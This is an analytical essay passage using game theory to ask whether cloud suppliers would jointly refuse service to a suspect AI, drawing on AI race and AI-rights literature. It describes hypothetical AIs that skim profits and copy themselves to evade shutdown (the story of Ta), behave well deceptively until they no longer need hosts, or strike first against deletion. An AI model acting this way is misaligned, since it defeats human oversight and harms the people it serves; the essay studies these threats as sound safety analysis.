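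Many companies are racing to develop AI, even though restraint may serve everyone's interests. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that their behavior doesn't reveal their incentives, just as chess champions might play chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She compares AI developers to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. In *Time* in 2023, she pointed out that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, so rushing could be the losing move.

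Her point also applies to suppliers. If a cloud firm keeps serving a dangerous customer, this doesn't prove serving it was in the firm's interest. But the gap between interests and behavior is also a problem for optimists, because an assurance game can't produce restraint if the players mistake it for something else. Researchers don't agree on the label either. Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND called their own model of the race a prisoner's dilemma.

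### Firms that care only about profit

The optimists' argument may hold even if executives don't fear for their lives. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that only want to maximise profit, and a disaster that affects them only by ending those profits permanently. They published the paper in September, after several heads of AI companies had publicly supported slowing down.

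In their model, each firm decides at every moment how fast to improve its AI, from not at all to some top speed. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate and sets a threshold for how capable an AI can be without danger. If either firm passes the threshold, a disaster could happen at any time. The *hazard*, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the more advanced firm is past the threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

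The firms can *race*, which means improving at top speed forever, or *pace* themselves by staying level with the safety threshold. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. What the firms do depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

| Hazard | What can last |
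|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing |

If the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable. With *g* at one half, *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

When the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth from racing outweighs the danger for both firms. They would rather race together than pace together, so this is deadlock. Between 0.5 and 1, both prefer pacing, but each may still race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races. That difference is tiny, but enough to make a profit-seeking firm race. Above 1, the leader gains by slowing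 down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The supplier model had a prisoner's dilemma region between deadlock and the assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no such region because its firms watch each other and respond, while the suppliers chose once, without seeing each other's choice. A firm that races ahead of a pacing rival can expect the rival to speed up too, so it can't keep the temptation payoff for long.

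This advantage weakens when firms can hide what they are doing. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys its AI, after a fixed delay. A firm could then race in secret and keep the lead it gained before its rival noticed. Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is low, and can survive any delay if the hazard is high. At hazards in between, pacing can survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay.

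Even when the hazard is high, pacing depends on starting early. If the firms are already far beyond the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up can mean losing so much growth, and facing so much danger in the meantime, that they do better to keep racing. This suggests that shared fear might do less to make suppliers refuse service if they discovered the problem late, when they could no longer expect much safety from cutting off the AI.

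Two months earlier, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh had studied firms that can't restart once they stop. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm can immediately see when its rival stops, the firms never go beyond a certain level of risk. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The argument works for any number of firms.

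This gives optimists an answer to the problem of ten suppliers each deciding independently. Suppose *p* is 20 percent in the supplier model and the suppliers decide one after another, each seeing the earlier decisions. If all the others have refused, the last supplier gets 0 by refusing and −10 by serving, so it refuses. The supplier before it can predict this, so it refuses too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. At 7 percent, though, the last supplier would gain 3 by serving, so the reasoning fails at its first step.

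The reasoning also requires that suppliers learn quickly what the others have done and trust that none will serve the AI regardless. In *Racing to Ruin*, if firms take too long to notice that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. The same can happen if each firm suspects that its rival is irrational and will never stop. When trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait until it can confirm that the other has stopped. A cloud firm might similarly keep a suspect AI's account open until it could see that its competitors had closed theirs.

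### Leaders who expect to die

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, relies much more directly on fear of death. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers the objection that some country would cheat. MIRI argues that leaders who understood the danger would keep a treaty and help enforce it, because they would expect themselves and their children to die otherwise. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has not used them against its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody would win the war that followed.

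MIRI thinks people who expect cheating are picturing the wrong odds, such as a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. It concedes that some country might be reckless enough to take that gamble. In Papenhausen's model, a leader facing a 5 percent risk would build alone unless doom were at least 19 times as bad as winning is good. But MIRI believes nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so building one would be suicide. As the risk *p* approaches 100 percent, the prize counts for almost nothing, and a side will pause even if it has almost no trust in its rival.

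The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether leaders accept MIRI's estimate of the danger. MIRI doesn't rely on every leader doing so. It wants monitoring and strict enforcement, including military force if necessary, and expects that a coalition of frightened powers could deter a leader who disagreed. Katzke and Futerman, by contrast, think informed, rational states would have so little reason to cheat that a treaty would probably need little enforcement.

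### From building an AI to serving one

In some ways, shared fear should work better for refusal than for the race. A supplier that refuses a suspect AI loses one customer, whereas a state that holds back gives up a chance at military supremacy. Suppose the customer (*W*) is worth 1 percent of a large cloud firm's value (*D*), and a catastrophe would destroy the firm. The crossover in Papenhausen's formula is then 1/101, or about 1 percent. Even if a hostile AI had a one in ten chance of causing the catastrophe, the firm would want to join a general refusal once the chance of hostility passed about 10 percent.

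Being the only one to hold back is also less frightening for a supplier than for a government in an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. A supplier that refuses alone doesn't usually have to fear being ruled by the competitor that takes its customer. It loses only its share of the AI's business, *b2* in the supplier model.

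The target is also easier to agree on than in a treaty against superintelligence, which has to cover every possible project, including secret ones, and concerns a machine that nobody has built. Suppliers considering refusal can examine one system's records and past actions. They can all receive the same warning, and they can restore service if it proves false.

But a supplier that refuses to serve a suspect AI loses income immediately. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops developing AI continues to profit from the technology it has, because only further development is dangerous. Other businesses may also rely on the suspect AI, and they would press the supplier to keep it running. Katzke and Futerman think states could agree to control superintelligence partly because it doesn't exist yet and so isn't part of anyone's economy, and partly because its development would be easy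 to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. A suspect AI that is already running may be part of the economy, and it could be hard to distinguish from a data centre's ordinary customers if it hides among them.

The danger may not be shared, either. Fudenberg and Koh assume a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and MIRI assumes one that kills everyone. The Brown University agent, however, might never harm the company that hosts it. Its suppliers might refuse out of decency or to protect their reputations, but under the optimists' argument they have little reason to unless they expect the agent to threaten them too.

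Finally, suppliers would not know whether the AI was guilty. MIRI's argument is strongest when leaders are almost certain they would die. Evidence short of proof could easily leave suppliers closer to the 95-to-5 odds that MIRI admits might tempt a reckless state. With the supplier model's original numbers, a 5 percent chance of hostility puts the suppliers in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it could earn by serving alone.

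## The case for a prisoner's dilemma: commercial and national rivalry

Pessimists think odds like these will be the normal case, because early evidence against a suspect AI will be weak, while the income from serving it is certain. A supplier that refuses loses that income to whichever rival takes the account, and refusing doesn't make it any safer.

AI developers already face a similar problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a firm that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares failures of cooperation in labour markets and AI governance, adds that when one country tightens its safety rules alone, development and its risks move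 to less cautious countries. This problem is even greater for refusing service than for AI development, because a running AI may only need to copy itself to another host, while a research programme needs time to relocate its staff and machines.

Optimists can reply that a sufficiently frightened rival won't take the account. Competition also reduces the gain from serving, but only when more than one supplier serves. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), suppliers competing to serve an AI bid down the price until each earns no more than it would without a deal, which would make *b2*, the gain when both suppliers serve, zero. When every other supplier has refused, the last one can charge whatever the AI is able to pay. This gain from serving alone determines whether the suppliers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

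### RAND's model of the race

The best-known formal version of the pessimists' case is about countries. In a 2025 report for RAND, Abraham and colleagues imagine two countries, such as the United States and China, that each choose once between a baseline pace of AI development and an accelerated pace that gives safety less priority. Neither sees the other's choice. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The model has four quantities:

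- *A* is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the smaller payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- *c* is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still gets there first when the other accelerates. It is less than one half.

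If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. These are the expected payoffs to one country:

| | Other stays at baseline | Other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| Accelerate | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If the other country accelerates, both will bear *c* in any case. Accelerating too raises a country's chance of being first from *x* to one half, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). This is always positive, so the country accelerates. If the other stays at baseline, accelerating has the same benefit but now brings on the cost. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

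(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, when *c* is larger.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. The benefit of accelerating is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, and the result depends on whether *c* is above or below that:

| Result for one country | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
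| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It stays at baseline alone | 3 | 1 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

The report's title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describes only one of its two results. An optimist could cite the same inequality and argue that *c* is large. Even so, when *c* is 3, a country does better to hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too.

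Abraham and colleagues list several assumptions that could change the result. The country that comes second might learn from the first country's efforts and do better than it. Accelerating might cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the country down. And the danger might be greater if both countries accelerate than if only one does. The same change produced chicken and harmony in the supplier model.

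Suppliers also give up a larger share of the prize when they hold back. In RAND's model, as in Roussel and colleagues', two countries that hold back still have an even chance of getting AGI first, whereas suppliers that refuse service give up the AI's business. Suppose mutual restraint in the race also meant that nobody got AGI, and was worth 0. With the same *A*, *B* and *x*, restraint would be an equilibrium only if *c* were above 8, rather than above 2. But a supplier's prize is much smaller, because a hosting contract doesn't bring lasting military or economic power over rivals.

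A later RAND paper on the same problem, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. In the model, new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike all make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides.

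Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry more about the belief that the first country to get AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because that belief drives an all-out race. They want the United States to become more resilient and better able to counter an AI-armed rival, whoever gets AGI first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, these changes would raise *B*. If *B* were 7 instead of 2, the benefit of accelerating would fall to 0.75, and the countries would be in an assurance game even with *c* at 1.

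### Racing at an expected loss

Tan is more pessimistic than Abraham and colleagues, because he thinks that once a race has begun, even a very large shared danger won't stop it. In his model, the first country to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The AGI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability *π*, and if it isn't, each country loses *D*. If the leader takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are:

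- Leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The cancellation effect applies here too. The expected loss from ruin is the same for the leader and the follower, so leading beats following whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. But the leader's payoff is positive only when *πV* is greater than *I* plus the expected loss. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". In this range, a country deploys despite the negative expected value because letting its rival deploy would be worse.

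For example, let *π* be 50 percent, *I* be 10 and *D* be 100. Leading is better than following if the AGI is worth more than 20, but the leader expects a loss unless it is worth at least 120. If it is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50. Doubling *D* to 200 leaves the first threshold at 20 and raises the second to 220. A worse catastrophe therefore only widens the range of AGI values at which countries deploy at an expected loss.

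Tan also considers a country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. With *D* at 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss from ruin by 10, enough to offset the whole investment. It would then rush to deploy even an AGI that was worth almost nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and gives Elon Musk's stated reasons for founding xAI as an example. A cloud firm might similarly keep serving a suspect AI because it thinks it would monitor the AI better than the next host. It could be right, but if every supplier trusts its own monitoring most, the AI will always have a host.

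The optimists' best reply is that these comparisons all assume the rival will deploy. Suppose that neither country gains or loses anything if both wait, and that each has an even chance of being first if both rush. When the AGI is worth 60, a country's payoffs are then:

- 0 if both wait
- −30 if it deploys alone
- −40 if both rush
- −50 if it waits and the rival deploys

This is an assurance game, as is every case in the suicide region, because deploying first there is by definition worse than a payoff of 0 but better than following. Tan and the optimists can therefore agree on every payoff and disagree only about whether both sides can still wait. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because, once a race is under way, each country expects the other to continue. He also doubts that a smaller disaster would slow them down, since it would change only their estimates of *D*.

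Suppliers would start in a similar position, since they would probably all be serving the AI, or ready to, when the evidence emerged. But a supplier can stop serving at any time, unlike a country that has deployed AGI. If one supplier continues for a day, the others can still persuade it to stop, provided the AI hasn't escaped their control by then.

Tan also assumes that the follower gets almost nothing. In his model, the suicide region disappears if the two competitors share the prize equally. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of the argument, contrasts the race with a normal market, where nobody would build a product with a 50 percent chance of exploding.

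Renting out servers is a normal market, but in the supplier model, suppliers that expect each other to serve can still serve at an expected loss. A smaller prize lowers the amount of trust they need to avoid this. In the example above, a country facing a prize of 60 does better to wait if it is more than 25 percent sure that its rival will wait too. If the prize is 110, it has to be more than 82 percent sure.

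### The temptation to break out

*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the most influential version of the argument about national rivalry. In one of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) thought a safety treaty between America and China was fanciful. He argued that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind forever.

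He drew a comparison with the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's lost 292 soldiers and killed tens of thousands. He expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each side in a treaty would therefore be tempted to "break out" by starting a secret crash programme, and would fear that the other was about to do the same.

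Aschenbrenner thought some arms control could work. When America and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could overpower the other by secretly building a few more. A ban on all nuclear weapons would have been far less stable, because the first country to cheat would have had an enormous advantage. He thought a treaty on superintelligence would resemble the ban. Tan finds a related problem even with perfect monitoring. A country can be careful while it sees that its rival is far behind, but if it sees that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe AGI first.

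Aschenbrenner made this forecast in 2024, when he expected AGI in about 2027 and thought the Chinese government had yet to grasp its importance. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require. We still don't know from this whether a treaty would hold despite the temptation Aschenbrenner described.

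Some critics think Aschenbrenner misjudged the temptation to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then reject it. They argue that racing increases several dangers for the country that races, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters believe, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. When a rival responds this way, the temptation payoff is hard to keep, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Aschenbrenner thought that a close race would leave no time for safety. He proposed that America and its allies get about two years ahead, use part of that lead to work on safety, and then offer China a deal.

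A cloud firm that secretly served a suspect AI would gain a customer, but not the power to dominate other cloud firms. By Aschenbrenner's test, an agreement to refuse service is therefore more like the arms control of the 1980s than a ban on nuclear weapons. But a single firm that cheats may be enough to keep the AI running, and in that respect the agreement is as fragile as a ban.

If the suspect AI were one of a country's most capable models, the government would also have far more to lose from shutting it down than the data centre hosting it would. The government might believe that switching the model off would let a rival take the lead, and then all the arguments about the race would apply in full.

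### Why overfishing gets easier and AGI might not

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) asks why rivals in other fields sometimes learn to cooperate. Overfishing begins as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each fleet does best by taking as much as it can while the others hold back. As stocks fall, fleets gain less by cheating, and because they meet season after season, they can punish those who cheat. Eventually each fleet gains more from a healthy sea than from overfishing while the others hold back, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

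The blogger thinks AGI will remain a prisoner's dilemma because it lacks the features that changed the incentives in fishing. Using AI doesn't wear it out, and a leader's advantage may grow. The race may have only one round, because the first to succeed could lock in its position. A rival's progress or a flaw in its AI may also be invisible, unlike a collapsing fishery, which everyone can see.

A suspect AI falls somewhere between the two. If it earned its money by extortion, as the Brown University agent does, it could become a better customer as it did more harm. But suppliers deal with one another repeatedly, and each new bill gives a host another chance to refuse. Hospitals and utilities would notice attacks on their own systems, even if they couldn't trace them to a particular data centre. Suppliers might not have time to learn from the damage, though. A fishery can decline for years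 before fleets change how they fish, and in that time an AI might stop needing its original hosts.

The blogger also describes an "escape hatch" from the dilemma, similar to the argument Papenhausen later made with numbers. A country can enjoy the prize only if it controls the AGI it builds, and racing makes control less likely. If both sides came to believe this, racing alone would look much less attractive and the game would move towards a stag hunt. But as long as the people in charge believe in the prize, it can keep them racing even if it isn't real.

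This reply is weaker for suppliers, because a hostile AI can pay its hosting bills for months before it harms them, whereas a hostile AGI is worth nothing to the country that built it. In Papenhausen's model, the expected prize shrinks as the probability of doom rises. In the supplier model, the gain from being the only supplier to serve the AI stays the same however likely the AI is to be hostile.

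### Pressure from inside the firm

The analysis so far has treated each supplier as a single player with one set of interests. Steve Newman's *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* (2023) looks instead at the people who would have to make the decision. Newman was writing shortly after OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back under pressure. He left aside whether the board was right and asked why people with the formal power to make such a drastic decision couldn't uphold it.

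Money was part of the reason. Senior employees were about to sell shares in a deal that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have made some of them millions of dollars each. The deal would have collapsed without Altman. Newman expects similar resistance to shutting down an AI. Staff, investors and customers would each know what they stood to lose, while the benefit would be a somewhat smaller chance of disaster, spread across everyone on Earth.

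Executives may have more to lose in a catastrophe than their firm does, but Newman's example shows that they may also have more to gain personally from keeping the AI running.

If a shutdown worked, people might never know that it had been necessary. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold, and everyone on board died. Newman points out that if NASA had delayed the launch, there would have been no explosion to prove the engineers right. He thinks people in this position tend to wait for one more forecast or test until they have almost no time left. NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached because moving it would have delayed the mission. By the time the storm was clearly becoming a hurricane, it was too late to move the rocket.

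None of this requires a winner-takes-all prize, or even a rival. A cloud firm with no competitors could still delay refusing service because its customers would be angry and its managers were unsure of the evidence. Newman therefore gives pessimists a good reason to expect suppliers to keep serving, but he doesn't show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Some of the pressures he describes would raise the gain from serving, and doubts about the evidence would lower the suppliers' estimate of *p*. Either could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but suppliers could delay in any game.

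One reader of the essay drew the opposite lesson from Altman's firing at OpenAI. This reader thought people supported the board at first because they assumed Altman had done something bad, and turned against it only when it couldn't give a real reason. The reader concluded that a firm with a good reason to switch off an AI could do so. This seems right, but evidence short of proof might not convince employees who were about to lose a fortune. Newman would rather give the decision to an independent body, probably part of the government, with clear criteria set in advance. His model is the range safety officer, who has no stake in the mission and can destroy a rocket that goes off course.

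Newman ends with a story about a fictional AI agent called Ta, which thousands of businesses rely on. Engineers discover that it has been skimming a customer's profits to rent servers for extra copies of itself and ask the board to shut it down. The board wants clearer evidence first and gives them 24 hours to investigate. Ta notices that some of its servers have gone offline and starts moving to machines its developer doesn't control. All the major American cloud firms then work together to find and remove it, without the rivalry that pessimists expect. But Ta has had time to copy itself into private data centres and onto the servers of foreign cloud firms that haven't yet joined the effort.

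## What a cooperative AI could offer to those who serve it

Ta, the agent in Newman's story, did useful work for thousands of businesses, so switching it off would have deprived them of that work and its developer of their fees. A suspect AI can offer its host far more than an ordinary customer can. It could write software or design drugs for the host or, if the host is a state, find weaknesses in a rival's defences. Pessimists expect such offers to improve as AI does, and the best one to go to the only supplier still willing to serve the AI.

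In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe how an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, since it needs computing power for almost any goal and humans own all the computers. They also warn that an AI whose goals differ from its owner's might try to move to a competitor in exchange for resources or a little freedom.

### Why the last host gets the best offer

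Salib and Goldstein think trade with humans could become more valuable as AIs become more capable, even if the AIs are better at everything. They compare the AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in 30 minutes. Doing them would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she pays a slower accountant $300 instead. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people well to maintain its servers, because it has better uses for its computing time. But if the AI were short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to seize the power supply and let them starve.

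A suspect AI that other suppliers have cut off depends on its last host, which can therefore charge it more. Suppose the AI's work is worth 60 and running it costs 10. Two competing hosts might earn only 4 each, but a sole host could ask for almost all of the remaining 50. In the supplier model, where the supplier loses 100 in a catastrophe, a sole-server gain of 10 is tempting only while *p*, the chance that the AI is hostile, is below 10 percent. A gain of 50 raises that threshold to 50 percent. If the AI bargained the host down to half the surplus, the threshold would still be 25 percent.

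When other suppliers refuse, the last host also gets the AI's discoveries to itself. A new weapon may give no state an advantage if every state has it, but the only state serving the AI could use the weapon against the others. The AI might also play its suppliers against one another to find one that would accept its offer.

### How a good record weakens refusal

The AI may be harmless and wrongly suspected, in which case refusal gives up real value. Or it may be hostile and cooperate only while it needs its hosts. As long as it needs them, a supplier would see the same useful work and prompt payments from either kind of AI.

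Suppose *p* is 12 percent and the sole-server gain is 10, so the suppliers are in an assurance game. If the AI then works for a year without trouble, how much a supplier should lower *p* depends on how likely a hostile AI was to behave as well. Out of 100 such AIs, 12 would be hostile and 88 harmless. If half the hostile ones misbehaved during the year, 6 of the 94 with a clean record would be hostile, and *p* would fall to 6.4 percent. If every hostile AI behaved perfectly while it needed its hosts, the clean record would not be evidence of harmlessness, and *p* would stay at 12 percent.

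The year also shows suppliers how useful the AI is. Suppose this raises the sole-server gain from 10 to 15, and the gain when both serve from 4 to 6:

| Share of hostile AIs that would have behaved well | *p* after the year | Game if the gains haven't changed | Game if the gains have risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.4% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Nine in ten | 10.9% | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
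| All | 12% | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |

In the bottom row, the suppliers have learned nothing about the danger, but the extra profit still puts them in a prisoner's dilemma. In the top row, the AI's good behavior pushes them toward one both by lowering *p* and by raising the gain.

Optimists can point out that bad behavior has the opposite effect. If a host caught the AI stealing, *p* would rise and the AI's future work would look less valuable. This would help against a careless AI, but a patient one would avoid giving its hosts that kind of evidence until it no longer needed them.

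### The cost of refusing a harmless AI

In an earlier example, a catastrophe cost each of two suppliers 100 and everyone else 10,000. Refusal was better for society once *p* passed about 0.1 percent, but only because the suppliers' combined profit of 8 was the AI's whole benefit. If its work were also worth 500 to customers and the public, the border would be 508 divided by 10,200, or about 5 percent. If it were worth 2,000, perhaps because the AI was close to curing a common disease, the border would be about 20 percent.

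The suppliers' own game becomes an assurance game when *p* reaches 10 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, suppliers that trusted one another might therefore refuse an AI that society would rather keep running, because they overlook most of the good it does as well as most of the harm. This is the opposite of the usual worry about suppliers, but it applies only if the possible catastrophe is limited. If the catastrophe would do a million in harm, society would be better off refusing even the AI worth 2,000 to the public once *p* passed 0.2 percent.

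A mistaken refusal does much less harm if it is temporary. If the AI would produce its 2,000 evenly over ten years, suspending it for a month would lose about 17. The loss stays small if investigators can settle the question in that month. But if the evidence remains short of proof, the suppliers must either restore service to a possibly hostile AI or extend the suspension and lose more of what the AI might produce.

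### When refusal is the attack

Salib and Goldstein also raise a more basic objection to refusal, which is that it could provoke the AI. Their game has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or ignore it. The human payoff comes first:

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore AIs | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

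This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein blame the law, which treats an AI as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it has a reason to delete or retrain the first. An AI that expects this has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

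In this game, shutting down an AI counts as an attack, even if it has done nothing violent. A supplier that refuses service therefore cooperates with the other suppliers but defects against the AI. If the AI could foresee a joint refusal, its best response might be to strike first.

Salib and Goldstein would change the game by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack each other would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it if one side broke it and won. But courts could enforce many small trades. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

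Giving AIs only a right not to be deleted would be less reliable, because whatever the AIs gained would come from humans. In one version of the game, an AI obeys only if it gets more than 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A lone attack is worth 5,000, which is enough for both. If it were worth only 3,999, it would not be enough, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

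The argument for trade also has a weakness. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value of later gains, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade has a one in a thousand chance of being the last, each side can expect a total payoff of only about 3,000, and no amount of patience would make trade better than a successful attack. Trade would be better only if that chance were below 0.06 percent. A suspect AI whose hosts were debating whether to cut it off would probably think the chance was much higher.

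Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even when trade is worth more, the result is an assurance game. If the two sides expected 1,700 trades, each would have to be 91 percent sure that the other wouldn't attack. With 2,000 trades, 50 percent would be enough.

This is a better argument for trading with AIs before they become suspects than for serving one after strong evidence has emerged. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have these rights before they can threaten humanity, and they expect people to override the rights if AIs do something terrifying.

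They also want humans to be able to shut AIs down, and they think even an off switch that only sometimes worked would discourage an attack. If the switch stopped half of all attacks, and a stopped attack left the AI with nothing, a lone attack would be worth 2,500 on average, and 834 trades would be enough to exceed that. But the switch works only if suppliers are willing to use it. A host that would serve a hostile AI for the right price weakens the AI's reason to keep trading peacefully.

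### Why bargains with an AI may fail

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard theory of war to ask when the two sides could reach a deal. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, each can expect to get 40 percent of those resources by fighting. Both would do better with an even split.

Such a deal can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each will demand at least 56 percent, and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks this is especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and there is no earlier war to learn from. Both sides may also bluff. A host bargaining with a suspect AI would face a similar problem, since the host might not know whether the AI could run somewhere else.

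A deal can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing resources worth 100 now and another 100 later. A war now would destroy a fifth of both, and humans would have a 90 percent chance of winning the rest, so fighting is worth 144 to them. If they wait, the AI's chance of winning rises to 90 percent. It could then expect 72 of the later resources by fighting, so it would leave humans no more than 28. Even if the AI gave them all 100 now, humans would end up with at most 128, so they do better to fight now, although war destroys resources that both sides want.

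Some bargains fail because the bargain itself shifts power from one side to the other. Goldstein gives the example of the Golan Heights, where compromise was very difficult because whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage. He thinks an AI's right to improve itself and an off switch would present the same problem. Computing time probably presents it too, since each hour a host sells could help the AI find other hosts, which would leave the first host with less power to stop it.

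Humans collectively would have reason to refuse service early, before their position weakened, but a single host would have less reason to, since another supplier might keep the AI running.

Goldstein nevertheless recommends more trade between humans and AIs, because trade gives both sides more to lose in a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI could use the proceeds to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. They would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons. A host that had agreed to serve a suspect AI in secret would enforce such rules poorly.

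### What an AI's promise is worth

An AI that wants service now might promise to pay later. A harmless AI may keep that promise, but a hostile one has no reason to once it no longer needs the host. No court could make it pay, and current law doesn't let an AI make an enforceable contract. The promise is therefore worth less to a supplier who is more suspicious of the AI. If a supplier expects only a harmless AI to pay, a promise of 30 is worth 24 when *p* is 20 percent and 9 when *p* is 70 percent.

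Payment in advance avoids this problem. If the last host could lose 100, it would accept 30 in advance until *p* passed 30 percent, but a promise of 30 only until *p* passed 23 percent. Refusal is therefore easier to maintain against an AI that can only promise payment than against one that already has money or finished work to offer.

Some of what an AI delivers in advance is hard to check. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers what humans might buy from an AI whose goals conflict with theirs. They could check some evidence of its hostility immediately, but they might not know until much later whether its research was sound. They probably couldn't verify in advance that it would refrain from seizing power. A host could therefore count the AI's money, but would have to trust its most important promise, that it won't seize power.

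The post also notes that a single company may lack the authority to give an AI what it wants, such as a share of humanity's future resources. This obstacle is smaller for a suspect AI seeking a host, because a data centre can provide servers without anyone else's agreement, though it can't promise the AI legal rights or a place in the future.

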